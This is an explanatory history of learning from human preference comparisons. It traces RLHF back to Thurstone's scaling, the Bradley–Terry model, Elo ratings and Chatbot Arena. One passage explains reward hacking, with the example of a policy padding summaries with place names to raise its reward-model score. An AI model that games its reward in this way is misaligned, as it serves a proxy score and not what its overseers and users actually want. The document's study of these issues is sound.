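# Where learning from human preference comparisons came from: psychometrics, robotics, ranking and recommender systems

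## The method and the question of where it came from

Learning from human preference comparisons is a way of training a computer system when nobody can write down exactly what a good result is. People look at two outputs and say which is better. A statistical procedure turns many of these judgments into scores, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT in 2022. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have also used it in their language models.

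Lambert's textbook describes RLHF as now only one of several stages of "post-training", the work that developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. A newer stage rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Comparisons matter most when no answer is correct but most people would still prefer one. In the chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, for example, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better.

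RLHF is a recent name for a method whose parts are mostly older. A Stanford textbook on learning from human feedback draws on nearly a century of research in economics, psychology, statistics and computer science, and the page for a Stanford graduate course on the subject describes ideas "reinvented independently in each subfield". Many of the people who worked out how to ask for comparisons and score them had no interest in AI safety, and some had no interest in computers. Researchers disagree about how much those motivated by AI safety then added.

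### Two summaries of a news story

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council will close a bridge. Summary A reads, "The council will shut Mill Bridge for nine months from March to replace rusted supports." Summary B reads, "A local bridge is in the news after a council meeting." A labeller, a person who supplies judgments for training a machine, reads the story and picks A. She has made a pairwise comparison, judging which of two items is better without scoring either. If she had looked at A alone and given it six out of seven, that would have been an absolute rating.

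In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a system at OpenAI on labellers' judgments of which summaries of Reddit posts were better. The system could also summarise news articles.

The choices have to become numbers before a machine can do much with them. So each summary gets a latent score, an unobserved number, and a fitting procedure picks the numbers so that the differences between them predict what labellers choose. The usual rule for the prediction is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In words, the probability that a labeller prefers one item to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their latent scores. In symbols, if A has the score *a* and B has the score *b*:

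P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 1.1 and the formula gives A a 75% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction. Comparisons alone can therefore show whether one summary is better than another, but not whether either is good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that someone has to set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

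So far, only summaries that somebody has compared have scores, but the system will also summarise new stories, and no labeller will have seen those summaries. Stiennon and colleagues therefore took a language model that could already write summaries, added an output that produces a single number, and adjusted the whole network until its numbers predicted the labellers' choices. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeller's choice, so the penalty grows as that probability shrinks. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.29 if the labeller chose A (probability 0.75) and 1.39 if the labeller chose B (probability 0.25). The result is a reward model, a learned function that gives a latent score to any behaviour or text, including ones no person has judged.

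The reward model can grade summaries but does not write them. Reinforcement learning uses those grades to train the system that does. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that measures how well it is doing. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that regularly reads the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it settles on a rule, such as "on when the room is below the target, off otherwise". That rule is its policy, the part of a trained system that chooses what to do or say next.

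For summaries, the policy is the language model itself, and each action adds a piece of text. The reward comes only when the summary is complete and the reward model scores it as a whole. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the score a KL penalty, which grows as the trained policy's outputs move away from those of the model it started from. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Without such a restraint, the policy may engage in reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the designers did not want. For example, if labellers happened to favour summaries with many place names, the policy could raise its score by adding unnecessary ones. After this training, labellers can compare summaries from the improved policy, and the cycle starts again.

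### Five ingredients

The procedure comes apart into five pieces of work:

1. asking people for comparisons;
2. turning the comparisons into latent scores;
3. generalising the scores to unseen items with a learned function;
4. choosing which pairs to ask about;
5. optimising behaviour against the scores.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) divides the method slightly more coarsely, into feedback, label collection, reward-model training and policy learning. For the history, it helps to split reward-model training into scoring and generalising, because people did the first without the second for decades. A chess federation can rate every player who has played enough games, but it cannot rate a newcomer who has played none. A reward model can score an item that nobody has compared, because it works from the item's content rather than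 from past comparisons. This also saves labour, because labellers judge only a small share of what the system does and the reward model scores the rest.

Collecting comparisons involves design choices, such as whether labellers can call a tie and whether they see two items or rank several at once. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind project, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train game-playing programs and simulated robots. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. Preferences can also be inferred from what users do, such as which link they click. Search engines and recommender systems have long relied on this implicit feedback.

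Choosing which pairs to ask about matters because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Ten candidate summaries make 45 pairs, and a thousand stories with ten summaries each make 45,000. Asking about most of them would teach the system little. It doesn't need to ask again whether the Mill Bridge summary beats the vague one, for example. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the same comparisons, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and thought it would be ideal to estimate how much each answer would help the system before asking for it.

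Errors in the learned scores matter more when a system optimises its behaviour against them. A search engine can use the scores only to order existing pages, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning produces new items with increasingly high scores. The policy therefore drifts towards regions where the reward model has seen few comparisons and its scores are least reliable. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a reward model is judged during training by how well it predicts comparisons but is then used to steer an agent, and that one that predicts them well may still lead to a poor policy.

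### Three readings of the history

On one reading, RLHF combines existing methods at a larger scale. The best evidence for this comes from the researchers who combined them. Christiano and colleagues wrote that "our key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning", that is, to reinforcement learning with large neural networks. They said that others had already considered the basic approach of learning a reward function from feedback and then optimising it. They credited their scoring formula to the Bradley–Terry model and likened their rewards to chess ratings. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues similarly traced their reward modelling to learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that trains programs to put items in order.

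The changes of name fit this account. Kaufmann and colleagues date the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces a given numerical reward with judgments of which behaviour is better. Christiano and colleagues still used that term in 2017. The label RLHF came into use about four years later, at first for the same idea. This account need not make the achievement small, because much of engineering is making a known recipe work on problems far larger than its inventors could attempt. But it does require that each of the five ingredients already worked somewhere before 2017.

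Others emphasize purpose, holding that researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals built something different from what a roboticist or a search engineer would have built. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the joint work, mentions scaling up but opens with safety. When people write a goal by hand, they tend to use a simple stand-in for a complicated aim or get the aim slightly wrong, and the resulting behaviour can be undesirable or even dangerous. Learning the goal from people's judgments removes the need to write it. Leike, Martic and Legg of DeepMind stressed in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the system learns the goal separately from the behaviour that achieves it. They also stressed that because feedback continues through training, a person can notice and correct unwanted behaviour, which they called "a crucial part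 of any safety system".

Stiennon and colleagues gave a similar motive for their work on summaries. They argued that a summariser that makes up facts does little damage and is easy to catch, but that more capable systems with more important tasks will make subtler and more serious mistakes. Lambert also sees a shift at about this time, when researchers began to propose reward models as a way to study alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want) as well as to solve reinforcement learning problems.

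Nobody seriously disputes that concern about safety was the motive, but there is dispute over whether it shaped the method itself. A researcher who cares a great deal about safety can still build exactly what an indifferent one would have built, so this reading depends on finding a feature that earlier fields lacked or had no reason to want.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) give a less flattering account in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, arguing that "vestigial assumptions inherited from earlier technologies" return as blind spots in RLHF. Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control theory, where a reward has a definite meaning, such as whether a room is within two degrees of its target temperature. A preference between two poems has no such definite meaning, yet RLHF applies the same optimisation methods to it. The paper lists four assumptions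 with some theoretical backing, among them that preferences exist and that people can measure them, and six "presumptions" that rest mainly on common practice. Two of these presumptions are that pairwise comparisons can serve as a basis for human values and that a single model can represent many people's preferences at once.

A classical theorem justifies representing a person's preferences as a single numerical score, provided certain conditions hold. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* argues that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences drift while people are labelling and depend on how the question is framed. In complicated cases they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

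Pooling comparisons can hide disagreement between labellers. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers always prefer short summaries and 40 always prefer detailed ones. The fitted gap is about 0.4 in favour of short summaries, the same as if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each picked the short one 60% of the time. Only the first group has a real conflict of taste. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the broader point that pooled comparisons yield the outcome of a voting rule that nobody chose deliberately, rather than a neutral "human preference". Economists have long studied the defects of voting rules.

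In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether an annotator's answer reflects any preference at all. Survey researchers found in the 1960s that when they asked people the same question again some months later, the answers on several political issues were often close to random. They began to check for this by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues say that RLHF has not systematically adopted such checks. When they dropped the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those data include ratings on a 100-point scale, and they accept that choosing between two concrete outputs can be easier and can reflect stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

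The developers of RLHF did keep some checks. Stiennon and colleagues monitored how often their labellers agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. This measures one kind of reliability, how similar the results would be with other judges, but not whether a given labeller would make the same choice again a month later.

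## Thurstone's scale for handwriting and opinion, 1927

People who compare the same two things on different days do not always give the same answer. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, of the University of Chicago, made that inconsistency the basis of a unit of measurement. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) gives a formula for turning pairwise comparisons into latent scores, the second of the five ingredients, and states the conditions under which the formula should work.

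When Thurstone began teaching psychological measurement at Chicago in 1924, the subject was mostly psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical quantities. A standard exercise was to find a person's limen for lifted weights, the smallest difference in weight they could reliably feel. In his autobiographical essay, *L. L. Thurstone*, Thurstone asked, "Who cares for the exact determination of anybody's limen for lifted weights?" He gave his students pairs of crimes and asked which was more serious, or pairs of nationalities and asked which they would rather associate with.

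An experimenter can use a balance to check which of two weights is heavier, but has only people's judgments to go on for the seriousness of a crime or the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone put these judgments in a square table, where each cell held the proportion of students who chose one item over another, and asked whether a theory could restore a few erased cells from the rest. In *The Measurement of Value*, he complained that fitting a line between two columns might fill the gaps but would not help psychologists understand what lay beneath the judgments. He spent many months on the problem. His theory can restore a missing comparison between two items that people have compared with other items.

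### From a passing impression to a scale

When a teacher looks at a page of handwriting, some process in her leads her to judge it good or bad. Thurstone called this the discriminal process, and he kept the name vague on purpose because his argument works whether the process is mental, neural or chemical. The same page may seem slightly better or worse to her tomorrow. Over many looks, one impression comes up most often, and its position is the page's scale value, or latent score.

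A page's discriminal dispersion is the standard deviation of her impressions around that value, and it is larger for some pages than for others. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone gives the example of a page in beautiful but unusual handwriting, which judges would find harder to place on the scale than an ordinary one.

An experimenter can observe which of two pages the teacher picks, but not the impression each page makes on her. She picks the page that impresses her more, which is usually the better one. But even if page A is better than page B, A sometimes impresses her less than it usually would and B more, so she picks B. Such reversals are common when the pages are close in quality and rare when they are far apart, so the experimenter can use their frequency to estimate the difference in quality.

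To convert frequencies into distances, Thurstone used the normal distribution, or bell curve, to describe the fluctuations. He spaced the scale so that the fluctuations would be normal. He didn't claim that impressions follow a bell curve along a mental scale, because that would imply that the scale already existed. He called the result "at best an artificial construct". According to Thurstone's *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927), a perceived quality is not a quantity, and one page cannot be twice as good as another. The unit is the dispersion of whichever item the experimenter picks as a standard, and the zero point is arbitrary.

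To some critics this looked like cheating. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called it "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", in a passage that Adams and Messick (1957) quote in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*. They reply that the assumption of normal fluctuations can be tested. An experimenter can always stretch a scale until one item's fluctuations look normal, but the same stretching may not work for every other item. They worked this out most fully for a related method in which people sort items into ordered categories.

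### The law and its five cases

If two fluctuating quantities are normal, their difference is normally distributed too. (Strictly, this needs them to be jointly normal, which the law takes for granted.) The average difference between the impressions of two items is the gap between their scale values, and the first item wins whenever the difference is above zero. Working backwards from how often it wins gives the law of comparative judgment:

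*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scale values and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ the dispersions. The term *x*₁₂ is the normal deviate of the observed proportion, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 76% gives about 0.71 and 84% about 0.99. The last term, *r*, is the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. A teacher in a generous mood will think better of both pages, which makes *r* positive. A very fine page can make its neighbour look worse, which makes *r* negative.

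The law cannot be solved in this form, because every new pair adds another unknown *r*. Thurstone therefore set out five cases. Each keeps the simplifications of the cases before it, except that Case II replaces the single judge with a group.

| Case | What it assumes | The law becomes |
|---|---|---|
| I | One judge compares each pair many times, and *r* is the same for all pairs | The full formula |
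| II | Many judges compare each pair once, and their impressions of each item form a bell curve across the group | The full formula |
| III | *r* is zero | *x*₁₂ × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) |
| IV | The dispersions differ only a little | About 0.707 × *x*₁₂ × (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂) |
| V | The dispersions are all equal, and serve as the unit | 1.4142 × *x*₁₂ |

The number 1.4142 is the square root of two, which appears because each judgment involves the fluctuations of two items. Thurstone thought Case V fit for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be more useful. But Bramley (2007) remarks in *Paired Comparison Methods*, a chapter on comparing exam standards, that Thurstone seems to have used Case V most often. Case V requires much less arithmetic, which people did by hand in the 1920s. Thurstone pointed out that the psychologist Edward Thorndike had already scaled handwriting and children's drawings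 in the same way, without showing the theory behind it.

Thurstone's theory exposed a weakness in Thorndike's scales, which assumed that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) imagined three pages of increasing quality, each with a dispersion 1.5 times that of the page below. He spaced them so that judges would prefer each page to the one below it 71% of the time. Under Case V, the two gaps would be equal, but the upper gap is actually 1.5 times the lower one, because judges need a bigger difference to overcome the greater uncertainty.

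The reward models described earlier make the same simplification, since they give each text one score and no dispersion. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) restores the dispersion. It starts from Thurstone's formula with separate dispersions, then replaces the bell curve with a distribution whose shape a neural network learns.

### A prediction that can fail

If judges prefer handwriting page A to page B 76% of the time and B to C 84% of the time, Case V predicts how often they will prefer A to C before anyone compares the two. The normal deviates for 76% and 84% are about 0.71 and 0.99. Multiplying each by 1.4142 puts A about 1.00 unit above B and B about 1.40 units above C, so A is about 2.40 units above C. Dividing by 1.4142 gives a normal deviate of 1.70, and 95.5% of a bell curve lies below that point, so judges should prefer A to C about 95.5% of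 the time.

If a large group of judges chose A over C only 80% of the time, no set of Case V scores could fit all three results. The dispersions might be unequal, or the fluctuations might not be normal. The judges might also have used neatness to decide between A and B and elegance to decide between B and C, in which case the pages don't lie on a single line. There is far more room for failure with 21 items, where 20 gaps have to account for 210 proportions, than with three items, where two gaps have to account for three.

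The test is weaker as a check on the normal curve itself. Given the same two proportions, the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model predicts 94.3%, and distinguishing that from the normal curve's 95.5% would take well over a thousand judgments of A against C. Thurstone conceded that he had no proof that the normal curve fitted best, and suggested that someone try other shapes.

### Crimes and nationalities

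For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone gave 266 Chicago students all 171 possible pairs from a list of 19 offences and asked them to underline the more serious one in each. He estimated a score and a separate dispersion for each offence, and from these he calculated, for example, that 83% should think seduction worse than forgery. The actual figure was 82%. Other predictions were off by six or seven percentage points, and a few by eight or nine. Homicide and rape were at the top of the scale. When the students compared the two directly, 56% thought homicide worse, but the comparisons with the other offences put rape higher. Thurstone thought this reversal might be chance.

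Thurstone designed *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) as a harder test. The subjects were 239 undergraduates, and he deliberately kept the group's mix of religions and backgrounds. Each student received all 210 possible pairs of 21 nationalities and races and underlined the one in each pair they would rather associate with, guessing if necessary. He repeated 21 of the pairs, scattering the repeats through the form so that students would be unlikely to remember their first answers.

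Thurstone used Case V. His assistant Annette McBroom did all the calculations, which took more than forty tables. They left out proportions above 97% or below 3%, because near-unanimous answers give a poor estimate of distance. A proportion of 55% gets nearly nine times the weight of one of 99% under the weighting formula in Thurstone's 1927 paper. This difference is relevant to the fourth ingredient, choosing which pairs to ask about, though Thurstone asked about all of them.

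"American" scored highest, and the scores spanned nearly six units. The proportions Thurstone predicted from the scores differed from the observed ones by an average of 0.0299, or about three percentage points. The proportions for the repeated pairs differed by an average of 0.019 between the first and second asking, so part of the prediction error was probably noise in the answers.

That is a good fit for such a crude model, but the average makes it look somewhat better than it is. Thurstone tested the scores on the same answers he had used to calculate them. The scale is also six units long, so many pairs are far enough apart that almost any sensible curve would predict a near-unanimous answer, which lowers the average error. The repeats are a simple form of the check that Ghafouri and colleagues found missing from RLHF. However, Thurstone compared only the totals, which would not have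 changed if two students had changed their minds in opposite directions.

He returned to the question in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, submitted in 1931, using judgments of 13 nationalities by 250 pupils at a Chicago high school. Case V's average error was 0.0355. He then checked whether the dispersions were equal, as Case V assumes. If they are, plotting the normal deviates for one nationality against those for another should give a straight line with a slope of one. The slopes differed, so he tried Case III, which lets the dispersions vary, and the average error fell to 0.0249. Some of that improvement would be expected even with equal dispersions, because Case III has twice as many numbers to adjust. For handwriting, Hevner's *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930) reported an average error below 0.03 for Case V, which was about as good as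 its result in 1928.

### Groups that split

All these studies used groups, so they relied on Case II. The bell curve is part of how Thurstone defined the scale for a single judge, but for a group it is an assumption about how people differ. In the paper on crimes, he called this assumption "a weak point in the argument". He considered it safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of an item.

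Suppose page A is in a very ornate hand. Sixty of a hundred judges love it and place it three units above page B, while the other forty hate it and place it three units below. Everyone puts B one unit above page C, and each judge's impressions have a dispersion of one unit. Then A beats B about 60% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time. Case V predicts that A will beat C 83% of the time, but it wins only 63% of the time, because most of those who hate A also prefer C to it. The first result alone would hide the split, as it did with the short and detailed summaries, but the gap between the predicted and actual results for A and C reveals it.

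Something like this may have happened in Thurstone's data. In the 1928 study, the item "Jew" fitted worst, with an average error of 0.06, twice the overall figure. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice against Jews was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that opinion had two peaks, or at least an unusually wide spread. In the high-school study, he estimated that the same item had by far the largest dispersion, and it also fitted worst under Case V, which gave it a single score like every other item.

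He later worked out how such a spread could affect an election. Two candidates with the same average popularity split the vote, even if one of them is adored by some voters and hated by others. If a third candidate with some appeal enters, the divisive one can come first, even if the newcomer is less popular on average. The divisive candidate's admirers stay loyal, so the newcomer takes votes mainly from the other candidate.

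By the 1950s Thurstone thought the assumption that a group's opinions form a bell curve was "almost certainly not valid" for some subjects, such as foods like oysters and artichokes. He proposed assuming only that each person's own repeated judgments follow a bell curve, and building the scale from those. Researchers can then see from the results whether the group's opinions have one peak or two, but every judge has to make the same judgments more than once.

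## Bradley–Terry scores and Elo chess ratings

Thurstone's students judged every pair on his lists, so counting wins would have put the crimes or nationalities in roughly the right order. Counting doesn't work for chess players who have met different opponents, because five wins against masters show more skill than seven against beginners. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a solution in 1929, two years after Thurstone's law. His paper appeared in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001).

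Zermelo gave each player a positive number *u* for strength, and assumed that player 1 beats player 2 with probability *u*₁ / (*u*₁ + *u*₂). A player three times as strong as her opponent should therefore win 75% of their games. He then looked for the strengths that would make a tournament's actual results as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. His example was the New York tournament of 1924, which Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, had won. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Lasker wrote to Zermelo to point out that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before.

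Almost nobody else noticed Zermelo's paper. David and Edwards (2001) write in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that statisticians became aware of it only in the mid-1960s. By then they were using the same model under another name, because Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published it in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo. Bradley and Terry wanted to analyse experiments that compare treatments two at a time. They advised readers to take logarithms of the strengths, which puts them on a scale where equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* partly attributes the neglect of Zermelo's paper to his failure to see this.

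### From odds to the logistic curve

Zermelo gave no justification for his formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty that others found later. One of the shortest comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply along a chain. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite against C, then A should be a 6-to-1 favourite against C.

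Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Pick any item as a reference, and give every other item a score equal to the logarithm of its odds of beating the reference. The log odds of A beating B are then A's score minus B's. If *p* is the probability that A wins, and *a* and *b* are the scores:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b*

Solving for *p* gives 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), the same logistic formula that turned the scores of the two bridge summaries into a 75% chance. Setting *u* = e^*a* gives Zermelo's version again.

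Good's rule also explains why the logistic curve predicts 94.3% for the handwriting pages, close to the normal curve's 95.5%. Preferences of 76% and 84% are odds of about 3.17 to 1 and 5.25 to 1, which multiply to about 16.6 to 1, or 94.3%.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the model in 1959 from his choice axiom, which holds that removing some options does not change the relative odds of choosing the rest. Suppose 50% of diners order soup, 30% fish and 20% pie. If the pie runs out, soup and fish should keep their ratio of five to three, so 62.5% of diners should order soup. The axiom implies that each option has a strength, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. With two options, this is Zermelo's formula.

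### Fitting the scores

To fit the model, a statistician writes down the probability that it gives to each observed result and adds up the logarithms. The total is the log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σ log [1 / (1 + e^(loser's score − winner's score))]

The best scores maximize ℓ. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model using −ℓ as the loss.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score again leaves the results unchanged. In Zermelo's version, multiplying every strength by the same number has no effect either. To fix the scale, he made the strengths in his chess example add up to 100, while modern statisticians usually make the logarithmic scores add up to zero.

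Sometimes no finite best scores exist. If a player has won all her games, raising her score always makes the results more probable, so her best score is infinite. The same happens if every member of one group has beaten everyone they met from another. Finite best scores exist only if, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that when this condition holds, there is exactly one solution apart from the arbitrary constant. Zermelo's step-by-step procedure always finds it, though often slowly.

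FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, counts two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 when it calculates a newcomer's first rating. Even a player who has won every real game therefore gets a finite rating.

### Elo's running update

Refitting every score after each game would have been impractical for a national chess federation in 1960. Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Wisconsin, became chairman of the US Chess Federation's rating committee in 1959. Under the system he inherited, a strong player could lose points despite winning every game. The federation adopted his replacement in 1960, and FIDE followed in 1970.

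Elo (1978) explained the system in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*. Before a game, the two ratings give each player an expected score *E*, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Afterwards, the player's rating changes in proportion to the surprise. In the logistic version now common outside chess:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

new rating = *R* + *K*(*S* − *E*)

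Here *R* is the old rating, *S* is the actual score and *K* controls how far one game can move a rating. FIDE generally sets *K* at 40 for newcomers, 20 for established players who have never reached 2400, and 10 for those who have.

Suppose a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700, and *K* is 20 for both. The lower-rated player's expected score was 0.24, so she gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and her opponent loses 15. If she had lost, as expected, she would have dropped only about 5 points. With a draw, she would have gained about 5.

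This update is closely related to the Bradley–Terry fit. For a single game without draws, the log-likelihood is log *E* if the player wins and log(1 − *E*) if she loses. Now raise her Bradley–Terry score by a tiny amount. On the logistic curve, *E* rises at the rate *E*(1 − *E*). Dividing by *E* shows that log *E* rises at the rate 1 − *E*, and a similar calculation shows that log(1 − *E*) falls at the rate *E*. With *S* equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the slope in both cases is:

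*S* − *E*

Elo's rule therefore moves each rating in the direction that makes the latest result more probable, by an amount proportional to the slope. Computer scientists call this a gradient step, and they train neural networks by taking many such steps. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treats Elo ratings as an online method of fitting the Bradley–Terry model, meaning one that learns from each comparison as it arrives. One unit on the Bradley–Terry scale is about 174 Elo points, so a *K* of 20 corresponds to a step size of about 0.115.

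Elo derived his rule differently, by assuming that a player's performances follow a normal curve, as Thurstone had assumed for impressions of handwriting. He later called this assumption "superfluous", because the update would work with any reasonable curve. The normal and logistic curves both give the stronger player 76% at a gap of 200 points. At 400 points they give 92.3% and 90.9%. Elo calculated that in a 100-game match at that gap, the two predictions would differ by just over one game, while luck alone would typically shift the result by nearly three. The second edition of his book says that both federations had moved to the logistic formula in their computer programs. But FIDE's current table gives 92% at 400 points, which matches the normal curve.

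Online ratings are fast to update, but they depend on the order of the games. If the 1500 player beats the 1700 player and then loses to him, she ends up at about 1509.7. If she loses first and then wins, she ends up at 1510.6. A full Bradley–Terry fit ignores the order. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) compared the two methods using simulated judgments of 1,000 texts with known scores. The Bradley–Terry fit recovered the true ranking more accurately in every set-up. However, the texts had fixed scores, while chess players improve and decline, so a method that gradually gives old games less weight suits them better.

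### Circular preferences and similar options

Bradley–Terry and Elo give each item a single score, so they cannot represent circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scores imply that A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people sometimes break this rule systematically. He offered them gambles ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. The chances in neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so some people chose the larger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was obvious and they chose the better chance. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary test, so his experiment shows that circular preferences exist but not how common they are.

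A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three summaries A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each summary wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the majority choice in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Reversing all three majorities would leave the scores unchanged because, as Hamilton and colleagues explain, the fit depends on how often each item wins, not on which items it beats.

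Luce's axiom has a different weakness, which the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over one of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. If he is then also offered a second recording of the same symphony, which he likes just as much as the first, the axiom predicts that he will choose Debussy only 43% of the time. He would more naturally keep choosing Debussy about 60% of the time and divide the rest between the two Beethovens. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three pairs perfectly, so pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the error, which appears only when he chooses among all three recordings.

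There is less evidence on whether the preferences used to train language models violate the Bradley–Terry model in these ways. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* doesn't measure how often circles occur. Researchers can find a circle in one person's judgments only if she compares at least three outputs for the same prompt, in every possible pair. If she ranks the outputs instead, her list can't contain a circle, even if she would have produced one by comparing them in pairs.

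AI judges are easier to test than people because researchers can have a model compare as many pairs as they like. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues found circular preferences, which made the ranking of chatbots depend on which one served as the common opponent. To address this, they compared all the chatbots with each other and then fitted a Bradley–Terry model. So the Bradley–Terry model can still be a useful summary of data that break its assumptions, although its scores don't show the circular preferences.

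Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They train a model that takes two outputs and predicts which one people will prefer, without giving either a score of its own. They then look for a policy whose outputs people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. With the three summaries above, the solution is to produce each of them a third of the time. Circular preferences no longer cause a contradiction, but training must compare policies with each other instead of maximizing a score. The method also leaves open whether a two-to-one majority should prevail over the labeller who disagrees.

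### Ranking chatbots by public vote

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, applies the chess method to language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site first used Elo ratings and later changed to a Bradley–Terry fit, which suits language models because, unlike chess players, they usually stay the same between games. The organisation behind the site, now called Arena, has become a business, and *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* puts its annualised revenue in 2026 at about $100 million.

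A high place on the leaderboard is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models for *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

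To see how much a company could gain from luck alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance, but a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit. If the standard error is about ten points, the best of 27 identical copies should score about 20 points too high. The paper's simulations are harder to interpret because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

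Real private versions differ from each other, and some of the benefit of testing several comes from finding one that voters prefer. That is a fair way to improve a product, but it can also favour a version that suits only the Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues tested a related risk by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They then used a language model, rather than human voters, to compare the copies with a Llama model on a set of difficult Arena prompts. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Access to Arena data was also uneven, and the researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it.

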